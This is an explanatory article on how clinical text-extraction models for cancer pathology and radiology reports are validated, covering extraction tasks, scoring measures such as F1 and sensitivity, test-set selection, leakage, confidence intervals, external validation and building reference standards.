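# Validating clinical text-extraction models on pathology and radiology reports: what F1, AUROC and sensitivity show

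## What these models extract and how their output is scored

Clinical text extraction converts free-text medical documents into structured data, meaning named fields whose values a database can store, count and compare. In cancer care, the main sources are pathology reports, in which a pathologist describes tissue from a biopsy or operation, and radiology reports, in which a radiologist describes a scan. Doctors write both for other doctors, and the wording varies between hospitals and from year to year. Researchers and cancer registries, which record cancer cases for a hospital or population, need the same facts as codes. Trained staff have long read the reports and entered the codes by hand. Software now does part of this work, increasingly with large language models (LLMs), which are general text-generating models that a user prompts to return the wanted fields.

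A validation study tests whether an extraction model gets the facts right. Researchers run the model on reports for which they already have the answers, called the reference standard, and count how often the two agree. They then publish sensitivity, F1, accuracy and sometimes AUROC. All but AUROC are simple arithmetic on counts of right and wrong answers. What counts as one answer depends on the task, and the tasks differ more than readers might expect from the shared vocabulary.

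### The reports and the fields

Here is an invented pathology report on a lung cancer operation:

> Right upper lobe of lung, lobectomy. Invasive adenocarcinoma, moderately differentiated, 2.3 cm in greatest dimension. Visceral pleura not involved. No lymphovascular invasion identified. Bronchial margin clear by 1.8 cm. Metastatic carcinoma in 2 of 14 lymph nodes (2 of 5 hilar, 0 of 9 mediastinal). pT1c N1.

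A registrar would turn it into entries like these:

| Field | Wording in the report | Value in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Primary site | Right upper lobe of lung | C34.1 |
| Laterality | Right | 1 |
| Grade | Moderately differentiated | 2 |
| Regional nodes positive | 2 of 14 | 02 |
| Regional nodes examined | 2 of 14 | 14 |
| Pathologic stage | pT1c N1 | T1c, N1 |
| Date of diagnosis | None | An eight-digit date from elsewhere in the record |

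Most of these codes follow the data dictionary of the North American Association of Central Cancer Registries. In *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction*, Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues (2026) tested five LLMs on eight variables from that dictionary, using the records of 5,939 patients in North Carolina. The dictionary allows 7 values for laterality and 96 for the number of nodes examined. The models did worst on dates, probably because dates are often in a report's metadata rather than its text.

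As in the last row of the table, reports routinely leave out things a database has a column for. Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, used 1,113 reports on oral cavity cancer from a hospital in Kolkata, of which 711 gave no tumour thickness and 370 gave no depth of invasion. They treated "not stated" as an answer that a model can get right or wrong like any other.

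Radiology reports pose a different problem, because much of their meaning lies in the comparison with an earlier scan. Again an invented example:

> CT chest and abdomen, compared with 4 March. Target lesion in the right upper lobe now 31 mm, previously 24 mm. Mediastinal lymph nodes unchanged. New 9 mm lesion in the liver, suspicious for metastasis. No pleural effusion.

A researcher studying treatment response wants a list of lesions with the location, current size and RECIST category of each. RECIST, the standard criteria for judging response from scans, distinguishes target lesions, which radiologists measure at every scan, from non-target lesions, which they follow without measuring, and from new lesions. Builtjes and Hering (2026), in *Tracking Cancer Through Text*, used an LLM to extract all three types from 50 pairs of Dutch CT reports and link each lesion to its description in the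 earlier report. The researcher probably also wants a field for progression. That word does not appear in the invented report, so whoever fills the field has to infer progression from 7 mm of growth and a new liver lesion, and decide how much weight to give "suspicious for".

### Three tasks

The simplest task is to label a whole report with one category from a fixed list, such as "nodal metastasis: present". The list can be long. In MOSSAIC, a project of the US National Cancer Institute and the Department of Energy, the classifiers sort pathology reports into 70 tumour sites, 324 sub-sites and 626 histologies, by the National Cancer Institute's count. The output is a predicted class with a confidence score, according to HHS's *NCI-DOE Collaboration, MOSSAIC project*. Liu, Blake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using natural language processing to extract information from clinical text*,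 their review of 15 registry studies, that this approach works poorly for values that do not come from a list, such as dates or doses.

In span marking, or named entity recognition, the model marks the text that holds a fact and gives it a type. From the lung report it would return the characters "2.3 cm" with their position. A second step, relation extraction, has to attach each value to the right heading, so that 2.3 cm goes to the tumour and 1.8 cm to the margin. If the first step misses a value, the second cannot attach it. Marked spans are also still text, so in the registry work that Liu and colleagues reviewed, a person or program had to map each tumour location to one of 70 site codes before the data were usable.

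Field filling combines finding, interpreting and coding. The model returns pairs of field and value, such as "grade: 2", usually in a structured file format such as JSON. Registries need this form, and most LLM projects now attempt it. Unlike a classifier that chooses from a fixed list, the model can return a value that the field does not allow. The smaller models in the North Carolina study often returned a variation of a code's definition instead of the code. Fuchs and colleagues corrected the most common mistakes automatically and counted the rest as errors.

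The same model on the same report can earn different scores under these three tasks. Pathologists often record one tumour size three times, in the description of the specimen, the summary table and the final diagnosis. The model must find all three mentions in a span-marking study, but return only one value in a field-filling study. Pathak, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt, Plan, Extract*, merged duplicate mentions because LLMs tend to give each fact once and would otherwise be penalised for it. Scores are even harder to compare when studies also extract different information. Shankar, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, reviewed nine studies of breast pathology reports whose best models had accuracies between 87.7% and 97.4%. One study asked a single yes-or-no question of each report, while another filled up to 229 fields.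 The reviewers rightly warn against ranking such figures against each other.

### Three generations of tools

The earliest systems used hand-written rules, which combined dictionaries of medical terms with text patterns such as a number followed by "cm" near the word "tumour". Győrffy (2026) reports in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)* that MetaMap and cTAKES, two general-purpose systems of this kind, did well in narrow domains but needed laborious customising. Radiology had its own rule sets, including NegEx, which recognises negation so that "no pleural effusion" does not count as an effusion. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* traces the labelling tools that grew out of NegEx. Rules are transparent and need little computing power, but they miss any wording their writers did not foresee.

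BERT-type models came next. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learns general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on reports that people have labelled for the task. The overview *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports that CheXbert, a fine-tuned model, clearly outperformed the rule-based labellers. Labelling takes expert time and has to be repeated for each new set of fields.

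Prompted LLMs don't need labelled reports for training, though testing them still does. The user describes the fields in ordinary language and the model fills them in. *Large Language Model Applications for Health Information Extraction in Oncology* (Chen, Alnassar and colleagues, 2025) reports that all six studies it found from 2019 to 2021 used fine-tuning, compared with 8 of 18 from 2022 to 2024. Over the same periods, the number using prompt engineering rose from none to five. Registries have moved more slowly, and only one of Liu and colleagues' 15 studies used a generative LLM. The newest variant, the decision model that Mallick and Roy tested, appeared in September 2026. It is a language model that picks one option per question and gives a probability for every option, without writing any text.

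Newer LLM-based systems do not reliably outperform older methods. *Automated Extraction of Cancer Registry Data from Pathology Reports* (McPhaul, Kreimeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared Brim, a commercial LLM platform, with DeepPhe, a system that combines rules with a structured vocabulary of cancer terms. On 330 pancreatic cancer reports, Brim was right about T stage, the extent of the primary tumour, in 96.4% and DeepPhe in 83.6%. On N stage, which describes the lymph nodes, DeepPhe was marginally ahead, 96.4% to 95.8%. The T-stage gap probably overstates the LLM's lead somewhat, because the researchers had refined Brim's instructions on 150 other reports from the same hospital and ran DeepPhe with its default settings. In the lung study by Pathak and colleagues, the older type of model had the local advantage. A BERT-type model fine-tuned on labelled reports from the hospital that also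 supplied the test reports beat all five prompted LLMs.

### Who uses the output

Registries are the largest users of these models. Fuchs and colleagues note that a hospital registrar handles hundreds of cases a year, each taking several hours, and that a US state registry can take up to three years to produce research-ready data. Registries in the National Cancer Institute's surveillance programme already code site, laterality, histology and behaviour automatically by default. The software codes only the 23 to 27% of reports it can code with confidence, at better than 98% accuracy, and forwards the others. The accuracy figure does not measure how well the software would code the reports it forwards.

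The best models in North Carolina found the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time but came within 30 days about 85% of the time. Registrars need the exact date, but staff who search the same records for patients eligible for clinical trials can often use a date within 30 days to check whether a diagnosis is recent.

Research groups use extraction to build databases and to fill gaps in existing ones. Győrffy ran an LLM over 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports and compared the output with a database that clinical experts had compiled by hand. That database lacked a T stage for 1,136 patients, and the model produced one for 713 of them. These added values may be the system's most useful output, but the accuracy figures exclude them because there was no reference value to score them against.

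Clinicians are the smallest group of users but have the most at stake. *Performance of Natural Language Processing Model in Extracting Information* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 28 studies of radiology reports, lists fewer missed follow-ups and quicker handling of critical findings among the possible benefits. When a tool is used for these purposes, a missed finding can harm a patient, whereas a false alarm takes a doctor a few minutes to read. A single score that treats both errors alike is therefore not enough to judge whether the tool is fit for use.

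### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 100 pathology reports and asks of each whether it describes nodal metastasis. By the reference standard 40 of them do. The model flags 42 reports, and 36 of those flags are right. Every report then falls into one of four cells, which together form the confusion matrix:

| | Metastasis in the reference | No metastasis in the reference |
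|---|---|---|
| Model flags the report | 36 true positives (TP) | 6 false positives (FP) |
| Model does not flag it | 4 false negatives (FN) | 54 true negatives (TN) |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases the model finds. Specificity is the share of true non-cases it leaves unmarked. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV.

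| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 36 / 40 = 0.90 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 54 / 60 = 0.90 |
| PPV | TP / (TP + FP) | 36 / 42 = 0.86 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 90 / 100 = 0.90 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 72 / 82 = 0.88 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which is the inverse of the average of their inverses. The inverse of PPV is (TP + FP) / TP and the inverse of sensitivity is (TP + FN) / TP. Their average is (2TP + FP + FN) / 2TP, so F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). When PPV and sensitivity differ, F1 is closer to the lower value than their ordinary average is. For example, a model that flagged all 100 reports would have a sensitivity of 1.00 and a PPV of 0.40, which gives an ordinary average of 0.70 but an F1 of 0.57.

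F1 ignores true negatives. This loses information when scoring whole-report labels, but it is nearly unavoidable for span marking and open-ended field filling, because there is no sensible way to count all the spans a model was right not to mark. Pathak and colleagues therefore report three counts per model and no specificity. Across 53 lung reports, with the counts pooled over 13 fields, their best prompted LLM had 619 true positives, 115 false positives and 33 false negatives, so its F1 is 1,238 / 1,386, or 0.893. The fine-tuned model had 637 true positives, 38 false positives and 15 false negatives, for an F1 of 0.960. Most of the gap comes from the LLM's 77 additional false positives, since it missed only 18 more facts than the fine-tuned model. When a field has several possible values, one mistake usually counts twice in F1. For example, if the reference has grade 2 and the model returns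 grade 3, the wrong value is a false positive and the missing correct value is a false negative.

Accuracy includes true negatives, which can dominate the score. Liu and colleagues list an accuracy of 98.9% but a sensitivity of 72.3% for a set of rules for a spine surgery registry. Prevalence, the share of reports in which a finding is truly present, accounts for such gaps and also affects PPV and F1.

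AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case. Calculating it therefore requires a model that returns a score, not just an answer. Only one of the 15 registry studies in the same review reported AUROC, while eight reported F1 and eight reported sensitivity.

The unit counted, whether a field or a whole report, matters as much as the choice of measure. The strongest model in Mallick and Roy's test filled 98.6% of fields correctly, but only 73.3% of reports had all 25 fields right. A gap of about this size is expected, because if errors fell at random, about 70% of reports would have no errors (0.986^25). Builtjes and Hering found that 93% to 95% of individual lesion attributes were correct, but only 62% of report pairs were correct throughout. Which figure matters depends on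 whether the user needs one field or the whole record.

### The steps of a validation study

Published studies vary in detail, but a sound one follows six steps. They should preferably be done in this order, because a researcher who has already seen the scores can find reasons to revise any earlier choice.

1. Choose the reports. They should resemble the ones the model will meet in use, and none of them should have served to build it. McPhaul and colleagues divided 480 pancreatic reports into 150 for developing Brim's instructions and 330 for the test.
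2. Build the reference standard. In the same study one trained specialist coded the reports, and a second coded 33 of them again without seeing the first set of answers, to check that two people agree.
3. Set the matching rule, which fixes when an extracted value counts as correct. Győrffy counted "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" as wrong where the database had plain "adenocarcinoma", a strict choice that lowered the histology score.
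4. Compute the scores, field by field and with confidence intervals. Brim got T stage right in all 34 breast cancer reports that McPhaul and colleagues tried, but with so few reports the 95% interval runs from 89.8% to 100%.
5. Study the errors. On T stage in the pancreatic reports DeepPhe made 48 false positives and 6 false negatives, while Brim made 1 and 11. The first system overstates how far tumours have spread and the second understates it, which accuracy alone would not reveal.
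6. Check the use. Someone has to run the model where it will work, on current reports and with the people who will rely on it, and see whether the records improve. Of the 15 registry studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, five reported putting their tool to work in a real registry.

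## Choosing the reports to test on

A model's score applies to the reports it was tested on and others like them. Before relying on a published sensitivity of 95%, a reader needs to know which reports the researchers selected and which they excluded, how many contained the finding, and whether anyone had already used those reports to improve the model.

### Random and enriched samples

The simplest choice is a random sample of the reports that the model will process. Park, Choi and colleagues (*Leveraging natural language processing for efficient information extraction*, 2025) randomly selected 1,215 of the 13,751 breast cancer surgery reports that South Korea's National Cancer Center produced from 2005 to 2020. Apart from chance differences, such a sample has the same mix of common and rare findings and the same share of untidy reports as the archive, so every measure calculated on it also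 holds for the rest of the archive.

Random sampling yields too few cases of a rare finding to estimate sensitivity well. If 2% of reports describe the finding, 200 random reports will contain about four that do. Researchers therefore often enrich the test set by picking a fixed number of reports with the finding and a fixed number without it. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Extracting Pretreatment Pancreatic Cancer* used equal numbers of CT reports from each diagnostic group and acknowledged that this may have slightly inflated accuracy. Enrichment need not distort sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated from only one of the two groups. PPV, F1 and accuracy use both groups, so they change with the proportions the researcher chose. Anyone who knows how common the finding is in practice can reweight the results to match.

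Even sensitivity is reliable only if the true cases in the test set are typical, which depends on how the researcher found them. Searching the archive for a phrase such as "bone metastases" is quick, but it leaves out reports that instead mention "multiple sclerotic lesions, likely secondary", which are the kind a model might miss. Sampling within groups unrelated to wording, such as years or departments, is safer. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a study of how LLMs explain reports to patients, kept one report per patient from a pool of 2.3 million notes, then grouped those reports into inpatient, emergency and outpatient cases before drawing 200.

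Some researchers construct their own test cases, which lets them include as many true cases as they like. Shankar and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic study by Hart and colleagues in which accuracy was 11 to 32 percentage points lower on real breast pathology reports than on constructed cases. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, went from 99.0% to 87.7%, although the second figure is really a sensitivity. Its sensitivity fell from 97.8% to 87.7%, which is still a large drop.

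### What exclusions remove

Most studies discard some reports before they start, and the discarded ones tend to be difficult. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) turned hospital discharge summaries into tables, using MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital that approved researchers can download. They began with 331,793 notes and kept 300,720. Some of the discarded 9% were other types of note, but the filter also removed reports with disordered or severely incomplete sections. They found accuracy of at least 92% for every section they checked, but that result applies only to the summaries they kept.

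Excluding reports from a test does little harm if users can exclude the same kinds of reports in practice, but that can be hard. *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that fills registry fields for ten types of cancer using gpt-oss-20b, an LLM small enough to run on a single hospital workstation. The study excluded 30 of its 694 cancer operation reports because the patient had two primary tumours or a cancer outside the ten types, and measured extraction on the other 664. In use, the software has to recognise such reports, but over repeated runs it assigned them to one of the ten organs 55% of the time. A registry would then receive a record that looked complete but described the wrong cancer, or only one of two. The published extraction accuracy of 92.0% does not include these errors.

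### Keeping the test reports out of development

A cancer patient may have a biopsy, an operation and several follow-up scans within a year, each with its own report, and radiologists often carry the history over from one report to the next. If a patient's March report is in the training set and the June report is in the test set, a fine-tuned model can get the June report right because it has already learned the repeated passage. To prevent this, researchers should assign each patient to the training set or the test set before collecting the reports. The *MI-CLAIM checklist for generative AI clinical studies* calls for authors to confirm that they split their data by patient and that the test set is independent of any reports used for prompt engineering.

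Park and colleagues split their reports into 851 for training and 364 for testing. They do not say whether they kept each patient's reports in the same set, although their database gave each patient a single identification key. Probably few patients had reports in both sets, since the study sampled only about one in eleven surgical reports and most patients have few operations. The overlap could be considerable in a set of follow-up scans. Overlap helps prompted LLMs less because they have not trained on the patient's other reports, but the problem returns if a developer puts one of those reports into the prompt as an example.

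Choosing a prompt by its score on the test reports also leaks information from the test set. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a prompt on the same 100 test reports, and each version has a true accuracy of 90%. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the highest would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring prompt would appear to be about 94.6% accurate. Real versions of a prompt share many of their mistakes, which makes the inflation smaller. But researchers also rewrite prompts after reading the errors, and a rule added to handle an odd phrase in one report raises the score on those 100 reports without helping much on others.

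McPhaul and colleagues kept development and test reports separate when they compared Brim, the commercial LLM platform, with the rule-based DeepPhe. They first wrote Brim's instructions from published guidelines alone, without looking at any reports, and Brim was 85.9% accurate on the 150 development reports. They then studied the errors and found, for example, that pathologists called the same part of the pancreas the "head", the "cephalic portion" or the "proximal pancreas". After they added synonyms and clearer rules, accuracy on the same reports rose to 92.1%. Accuracy on those reports couldn't show how much of the 6.2-point gain would carry over to new ones. The researchers then stopped changing the instructions and ran them on the 330 reports they had held back, where mean accuracy was 96.7%.

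The held-out score was higher than the development score, which is unusual. The improvement evidently carried over to the held-out reports, and the development reports were probably harder. The development set may have included more of the oldest reports, since the whole collection begins in 2006 and the held-out part begins in 2009.

Choosing a model on the test reports inflates its measured accuracy, just as choosing a prompt on them does. Chow and colleagues tried three LLMs on all 893 of their hospital's reports, picked the most accurate, and reported its final accuracy on the same reports. The inflation is probably slight with only three candidates, but their later test on outside reports is cleaner.

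### Public reports that a model may have read

Even if a researcher keeps test reports out of the prompt, the LLM may have been trained on them. The risk is greatest for public collections. Anyone can download the text of more than 9,000 pathology reports from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US research programme that collected tumours from many hospitals. The risk is lower for MIMIC because its users must apply for access and accept limits on where they send the data. Alwakeel, Buck and colleagues (2025), who tested Llama models on CT reports of pulmonary embolism, avoided online LLM services to comply with those limits, while Schwethelm and colleagues used a Google service that retains no data.

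For BERT-type models, the overlap between pretraining text and study data is documented. *A scoping review of large language model based approaches for information extraction*, by Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke, covered 34 studies of radiology reports up to August 2023. Its tables list six studies that used the MIMIC-III collection, and five of them used a version of BERT whose developers had pretrained it on MIMIC text. Another study, by Jaiswal and colleagues, pretrained its model on the complete MIMIC-CXR set of chest X-ray reports and also drew its data from that set. Such pretraining familiarises a model with the hospital's phrasing but does not show it the correct labels, which annotators usually add later.

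Evidence that general LLMs have already seen the test reports is indirect, since developers rarely publish what they trained on. Saluja, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer type, stage and prognosis assessment from pathology reports using LLMs*, suggest only that the pretraining data may include pathology text. TCGA poses a greater risk than MIMIC because its clinical tables, which contain the stage of many tumours, are also public. Saluja and colleagues fine-tuned two models on TCGA reports, and these identified the stage correctly in 85% and 87% of other TCGA reports. Accuracy was 70% on 60 reports from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Prior exposure might explain part of the gap, but so might the deliberate fine-tuning on TCGA, the different hospital, or the choice of six digestive cancers that are easy to confuse. Chow and colleagues' LLM did much worse on TCGA than on private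 reports from Taiwan, so any benefit from having seen TCGA was smaller than the effect of other differences between the two sets. A hospital can largely avoid this problem by testing on its own unpublished reports, preferably ones written after the model's release.

### How many reports are enough

Suppose a test set contains 40 reports with nodal metastasis and the model finds 38. Sensitivity is 95%, but another 40 reports might easily have given 90% or 100%. A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. The usual textbook formula gives 88% to 102% here, which is impossible, so most careful studies use the Wilson interval. For a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases, its limits are

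(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 38 of 40 this gives 84% to 99%. At the lower limit the model misses one case in six, and at the upper limit about one in seventy.

For sensitivity, *n* is the number of true cases, not the number of reports. The table shows the effect of this when a researcher samples reports at random and 5% of them contain the finding.

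| True cases found | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval | Random reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% | 400 |
| 38 of 40 | 95% | 84% to 99% | 800 |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% | 2,000 |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91% to 97% | 4,000 |
| 380 of 400 | 95% | 92% to 97% | 8,000 |

The pancreatic test set of McPhaul and colleagues has 330 reports, but their published figures for DeepPhe correspond to only 29 true cases of metastasis. DeepPhe found 24 of them, a sensitivity of 82.8% with an interval from 65% to 92%. In the 34 breast cancer reports, its sensitivity for metastasis was 20%, which means it found one case out of five. The interval runs from 4% to 62%, so the result is almost no evidence of how DeepPhe handles metastatic breast cancer.

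Researchers can calculate a sample size in advance from the margin of error they will accept, usually with the formula *n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*E*², where *p* is the expected accuracy, *E* is the margin of error and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Schwethelm and colleagues expected 80% accuracy and wanted a margin of 6 points, so they needed 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.06² = 170.7, or 171 cases for each section of the discharge summary. Alwakeel and colleagues expected 90% and accepted a margin of 5 points, which requires 139 reports. Both calculations are for overall accuracy, and estimating sensitivity with the same margin requires that many true cases.

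These formulas also assume that every unit is independent, but fields from the same report are not. Chow and colleagues give an accuracy of 95.4% for prostate cancer, with an interval from 94.4% to 96.1%. An interval that narrow requires about 2,350 independent answers, which is the total number of fields in 94 reports with 25 fields each. A confusing report can cause errors in several fields at once, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Resampling whole reports, or whole patients if they have several reports each, gives a more realistic interval.

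### Repeated runs

LLMs usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can give different answers to the same report. Chow and colleagues measured this by running their system 30 times on the Taiwanese reports, changing only the random seed. The system's decision on whether a report described a cancer operation was right in some runs and wrong in others for 3.6% of reports, and its choice of organ varied in the same way for 1.8%. Longer answers were less stable. In prostate cancer, the F1 for lists of lymph node groups had a standard deviation of 0.40 across runs on the same report.

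The published accuracy of 92.0% counts a field as correct if most of the 30 runs got it right. Accuracy averaged over the individual runs was 90.8%, which is closer to what a hospital would get from running the model once. The difference was larger for the hardest fields. Accuracy on the pathologic stage group of breast cancers, for example, was 80.0% by majority and 74.9% averaged over the runs.

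Repeated runs on the same reports do not increase the number of reports tested. Thirty runs over 893 reports produce 26,790 decisions, and a confidence interval based on that number would be less than a fifth as wide as it should be. Chow and colleagues avoid this mistake in their main results but apparently not in their comparison with a commercial model, GPT-5.4 mini. In that comparison, they report 77.0% for their own system (interval 76.8% to 77.3%) and 75.2% for the commercial model. Counting each field in the 242 reports once would give a margin of roughly 1.2 points either way, and the two intervals would overlap. Saluja and colleagues calculated confidence intervals from five runs of each model. The spread between such runs reflects only the model's randomness on one set of reports, not how the score would change with different reports.

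### Testing at other hospitals

External validation means testing on reports from an institution that played no part in building the model or its prompts. Some writers use the term more loosely. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models in oncology, also counts testing on later reports from the same centre. Shankar and colleagues are stricter, and classed a study of four Calgary hospitals as internal validation because they belonged to one health system and the researchers had pooled their reports before training.

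External validation is rare by any definition. Greß, Otto and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automated Data Extraction and Secondary Use*, reviewed 14 studies of urological cancers, 12 of which had only internal validation. Of the 15 registry studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 11 had no external validation and 10 used data from a single centre. In Reichenpfader and colleagues' review of radiology reports, 7 of 34 studies tested their model on data from another institution. Shankar and colleagues found one such study among nine on breast pathology. That study, by Hein and colleagues, is also one of the two exceptions in the urological review. Its external breast test covered three biomarkers in 53 TCGA reports.

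Results from a single hospital can look very good, as they do in Park and colleagues' study. BioBERT, a BERT-type model pretrained on biomedical papers, averaged 98.6% accuracy in cross-validation, in which each fifth of the reports serves in turn as the test set. Accuracy for individual fields ranged from 95.7% to 100%. The reports were semi-structured and came from one breast surgery department, so BioBERT had 851 examples of much the same form to learn from. Park and colleagues caution that the model might not work as well in other hospitals.

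When researchers do test elsewhere, scores usually fall, but by very different amounts. Reichenpfader and colleagues list five studies with F1 scores for both settings:

| F1 at the original institution | F1 elsewhere | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95.4 | 94.6 | 0.7 |
| 96.0 | 92.8 | 3.2 |
| 97.7 | 92.6 | 5.1 |
| 98.0 | 85.0 | 13.0 |
| 74.0 | 39.0 | 35.0 |

The last row describes a model developed on reports from an Indian hospital and tested on MIMIC-II, an earlier release of the Boston records. All five studies predate the use of prompted LLMs in this field. A prompted LLM has not learned one hospital's style from thousands of labelled examples, so it should in principle generalize better to reports from other hospitals.

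There is some evidence that performance on one set of reports carries over to another. In *large scale evaluation of machine learning models*, GPT-4 identified follow-up recommendations with an F1 of 0.969 on MIMIC-CXR reports and 0.973 on a separate set of CT reports. That is a single question about each report, and recommendations tend to use stock phrases. *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025) describes a broader test. Six institutions each collected 500 radiology reports, 100 for each of five findings such as liver metastases or glioma progression. Each institution ran the same script and prompt on its own computers and compared the output with labels from local investigators.

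Moassefi, Folio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multi-Institutional Radiology Report Annotation*, give scores for four of the sites. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 90% to 94% at the Mayo Clinic, Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of California, San Francisco. The team developed the prompt at Mayo, according to Ridley in *LLMs perform well for annotating radiology reports*, so the evidence for good transfer comes from the other two hospitals, where the scores were hardly lower. The average at Emory University was only 66%, but that was with the older Llama 3 70B. An older Llama 3 model scored 84% in San Francisco, so the model's age may not fully explain the Emory result. The researchers also counted long answers as wrong even when the content was right, which would lower the score of a model that follows instructions poorly.

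Chow and colleagues' external test covers many more fields. They ran their system 22 times on 242 TCGA reports of six cancer types, and accuracy was 77.5%, compared with 92.0% in Taiwan. They attribute most of the gap to the reports themselves. Older US breast reports often omit hormone receptors, and many reports omit the edition of the staging rules that the pathologist used. Without the 13 of 51 fields that had such problems, accuracy was 88.0%. That is a fair estimate for reports that contain the information, but it is too high for a registry that wants to process an old archive, because LLMs sometimes fill in a value that the report omits. Chow and colleagues observed this in the TCGA reports, and the 77.5% figure includes those errors.

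They also tested a BERT-type model fine-tuned on the Taiwanese reports. On TCGA, it got 40% of fields right according to their results section, or 29% according to their discussion, and even hand-written rules did better. In the lung study by Pathak and colleagues, a fine-tuned model outperformed every prompted LLM on reports from the same hospital as its training data. Fine-tuning on local reports therefore seems to help with reports from the same source but hurt with reports from elsewhere.

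### What differs between hospitals

Templates have the clearest effect. DeepPhe got the T stage wrong in 21.4% of the narrative pancreatic reports but in 3.3% of those with a synoptic template, which is a fixed list of headings and values. Brim's error rates were 4.6% on narrative reports and 1.1% on those with a template. Narrative reports made up 72% of the test set, so DeepPhe's overall accuracy was 13 points lower than Brim's. At a hospital where 20% of reports were narrative, the same error rates would give accuracies of 93.1% for DeepPhe and 98.2% for Brim, a gap of 5 points. Klenske, reporting on the six-institution study from a 2025 radiology conference, also notes that accuracy was higher on better-structured reports.

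Converting scanned reports to text introduces errors before the model processes them. Software extracted the TCGA text from PDFs, and some mistakes remain. Such errors do not always prevent a high score. In a British study by Balasubramanian and colleagues, which Shankar and colleagues include, GPT-4o reached 96.1% on 111 scanned breast reports, although it had also helped to produce the reference standard.

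There is little evidence on how the language of the reports affects performance. English reports were used in 21 of the 34 radiology studies in Reichenpfader and colleagues' review and in eight of the nine breast pathology studies. *Accurate Clinical Entity Recognition and Code Mapping of Anatomopathological Reports*, which used 560 French reports from one hospital, warns that its results may not apply directly to other languages. It also cites earlier work in which entity recognition performance fell by 5% to 15% on external data without retraining.

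Hospitals see different patients. The external reports in *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* had conclusions about a third shorter than those from the main campus, and they included no cases of two of the 31 heart conditions. The model scored slightly lower on the external reports but still did well on most conditions. The mix of cases can also raise a score. Chow and colleagues' software correctly identified whether a report described a cancer operation in 95.7% of the Taiwanese reports and 99.6% of the TCGA reports. The Taiwanese set contained 208 reports that did not describe cancer operations, mainly biopsies and benign conditions, and the software misclassified 37 of them. TCGA consists largely of operations on known cancers, so the software had few chances to make that mistake.

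## Building the reference standard

After choosing the reports, researchers need a reference standard, the set of answers used to score the model. People produce these answers, and they disagree and make mistakes. Two pathologists can code "suspicious for lymphovascular invasion" differently, and an annotator can type 12 lymph nodes instead of 21. The scoring software treats the reference standard as correct, so each of these problems changes the model's score, sometimes raising it.

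### Three sources of answers

In expert annotation, people with clinical training read the same reports as the model and fill in the same fields, following rules written for the study. This takes a lot of time. In Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, five Korean breast surgeons spent about 1,025 hours reviewing the records of 1,366 patients by hand, or 45 minutes per patient.

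Registry data already exist, often for thousands of patients, and registrars coded them independently of the model. But registrars use the whole medical record, so a registry entry can include a date of diagnosis that the report lacks. A model that correctly answered "not stated" would then be marked wrong. Existing clinical data also have faults, such as the inconsistent metastasis labels in TCGA.

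Some comparisons with a registry use only totals. Kang and colleagues compared the stage distribution of 1,734 patients processed by an LLM with that of 9,447 patients in the Korean Breast Cancer Society's registry, and the two were very similar. This is weak evidence that individual records are correct, because swapping two patients' stages would leave the totals unchanged.

The third option is to have an expert mark each of the model's answers as right or wrong. This is the quickest method, but reviewers notice a wrong value more easily than a fact the model left out. The marks also apply only to that model's answers, so each new model needs a new review. For a test of a few hundred reports, independent annotation is usually worth the extra work.

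### From written guidelines to a locked reference

Annotation starts with written guidelines, which define each field and what to enter when a report does not mention it. Vijayaraghavan, Kawatra and colleagues (2026), in *A Semi-Automated Annotation Workflow for Paediatric Histopathology Reports Using Small Language Models*, describe writing theirs for kidney biopsy reports at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. They began with seven fields from a consultant and had nine after working through 100 reports. Their less obvious rules include treating any mention of rejection, even "no rejection", as identifying a transplant biopsy, and assuming cortex if a report mentions neither the cortex nor the medulla of the kidney. Each change to the fields meant annotating all the earlier reports again, which they did twice before stopping at 400 of the 2,111 reports.

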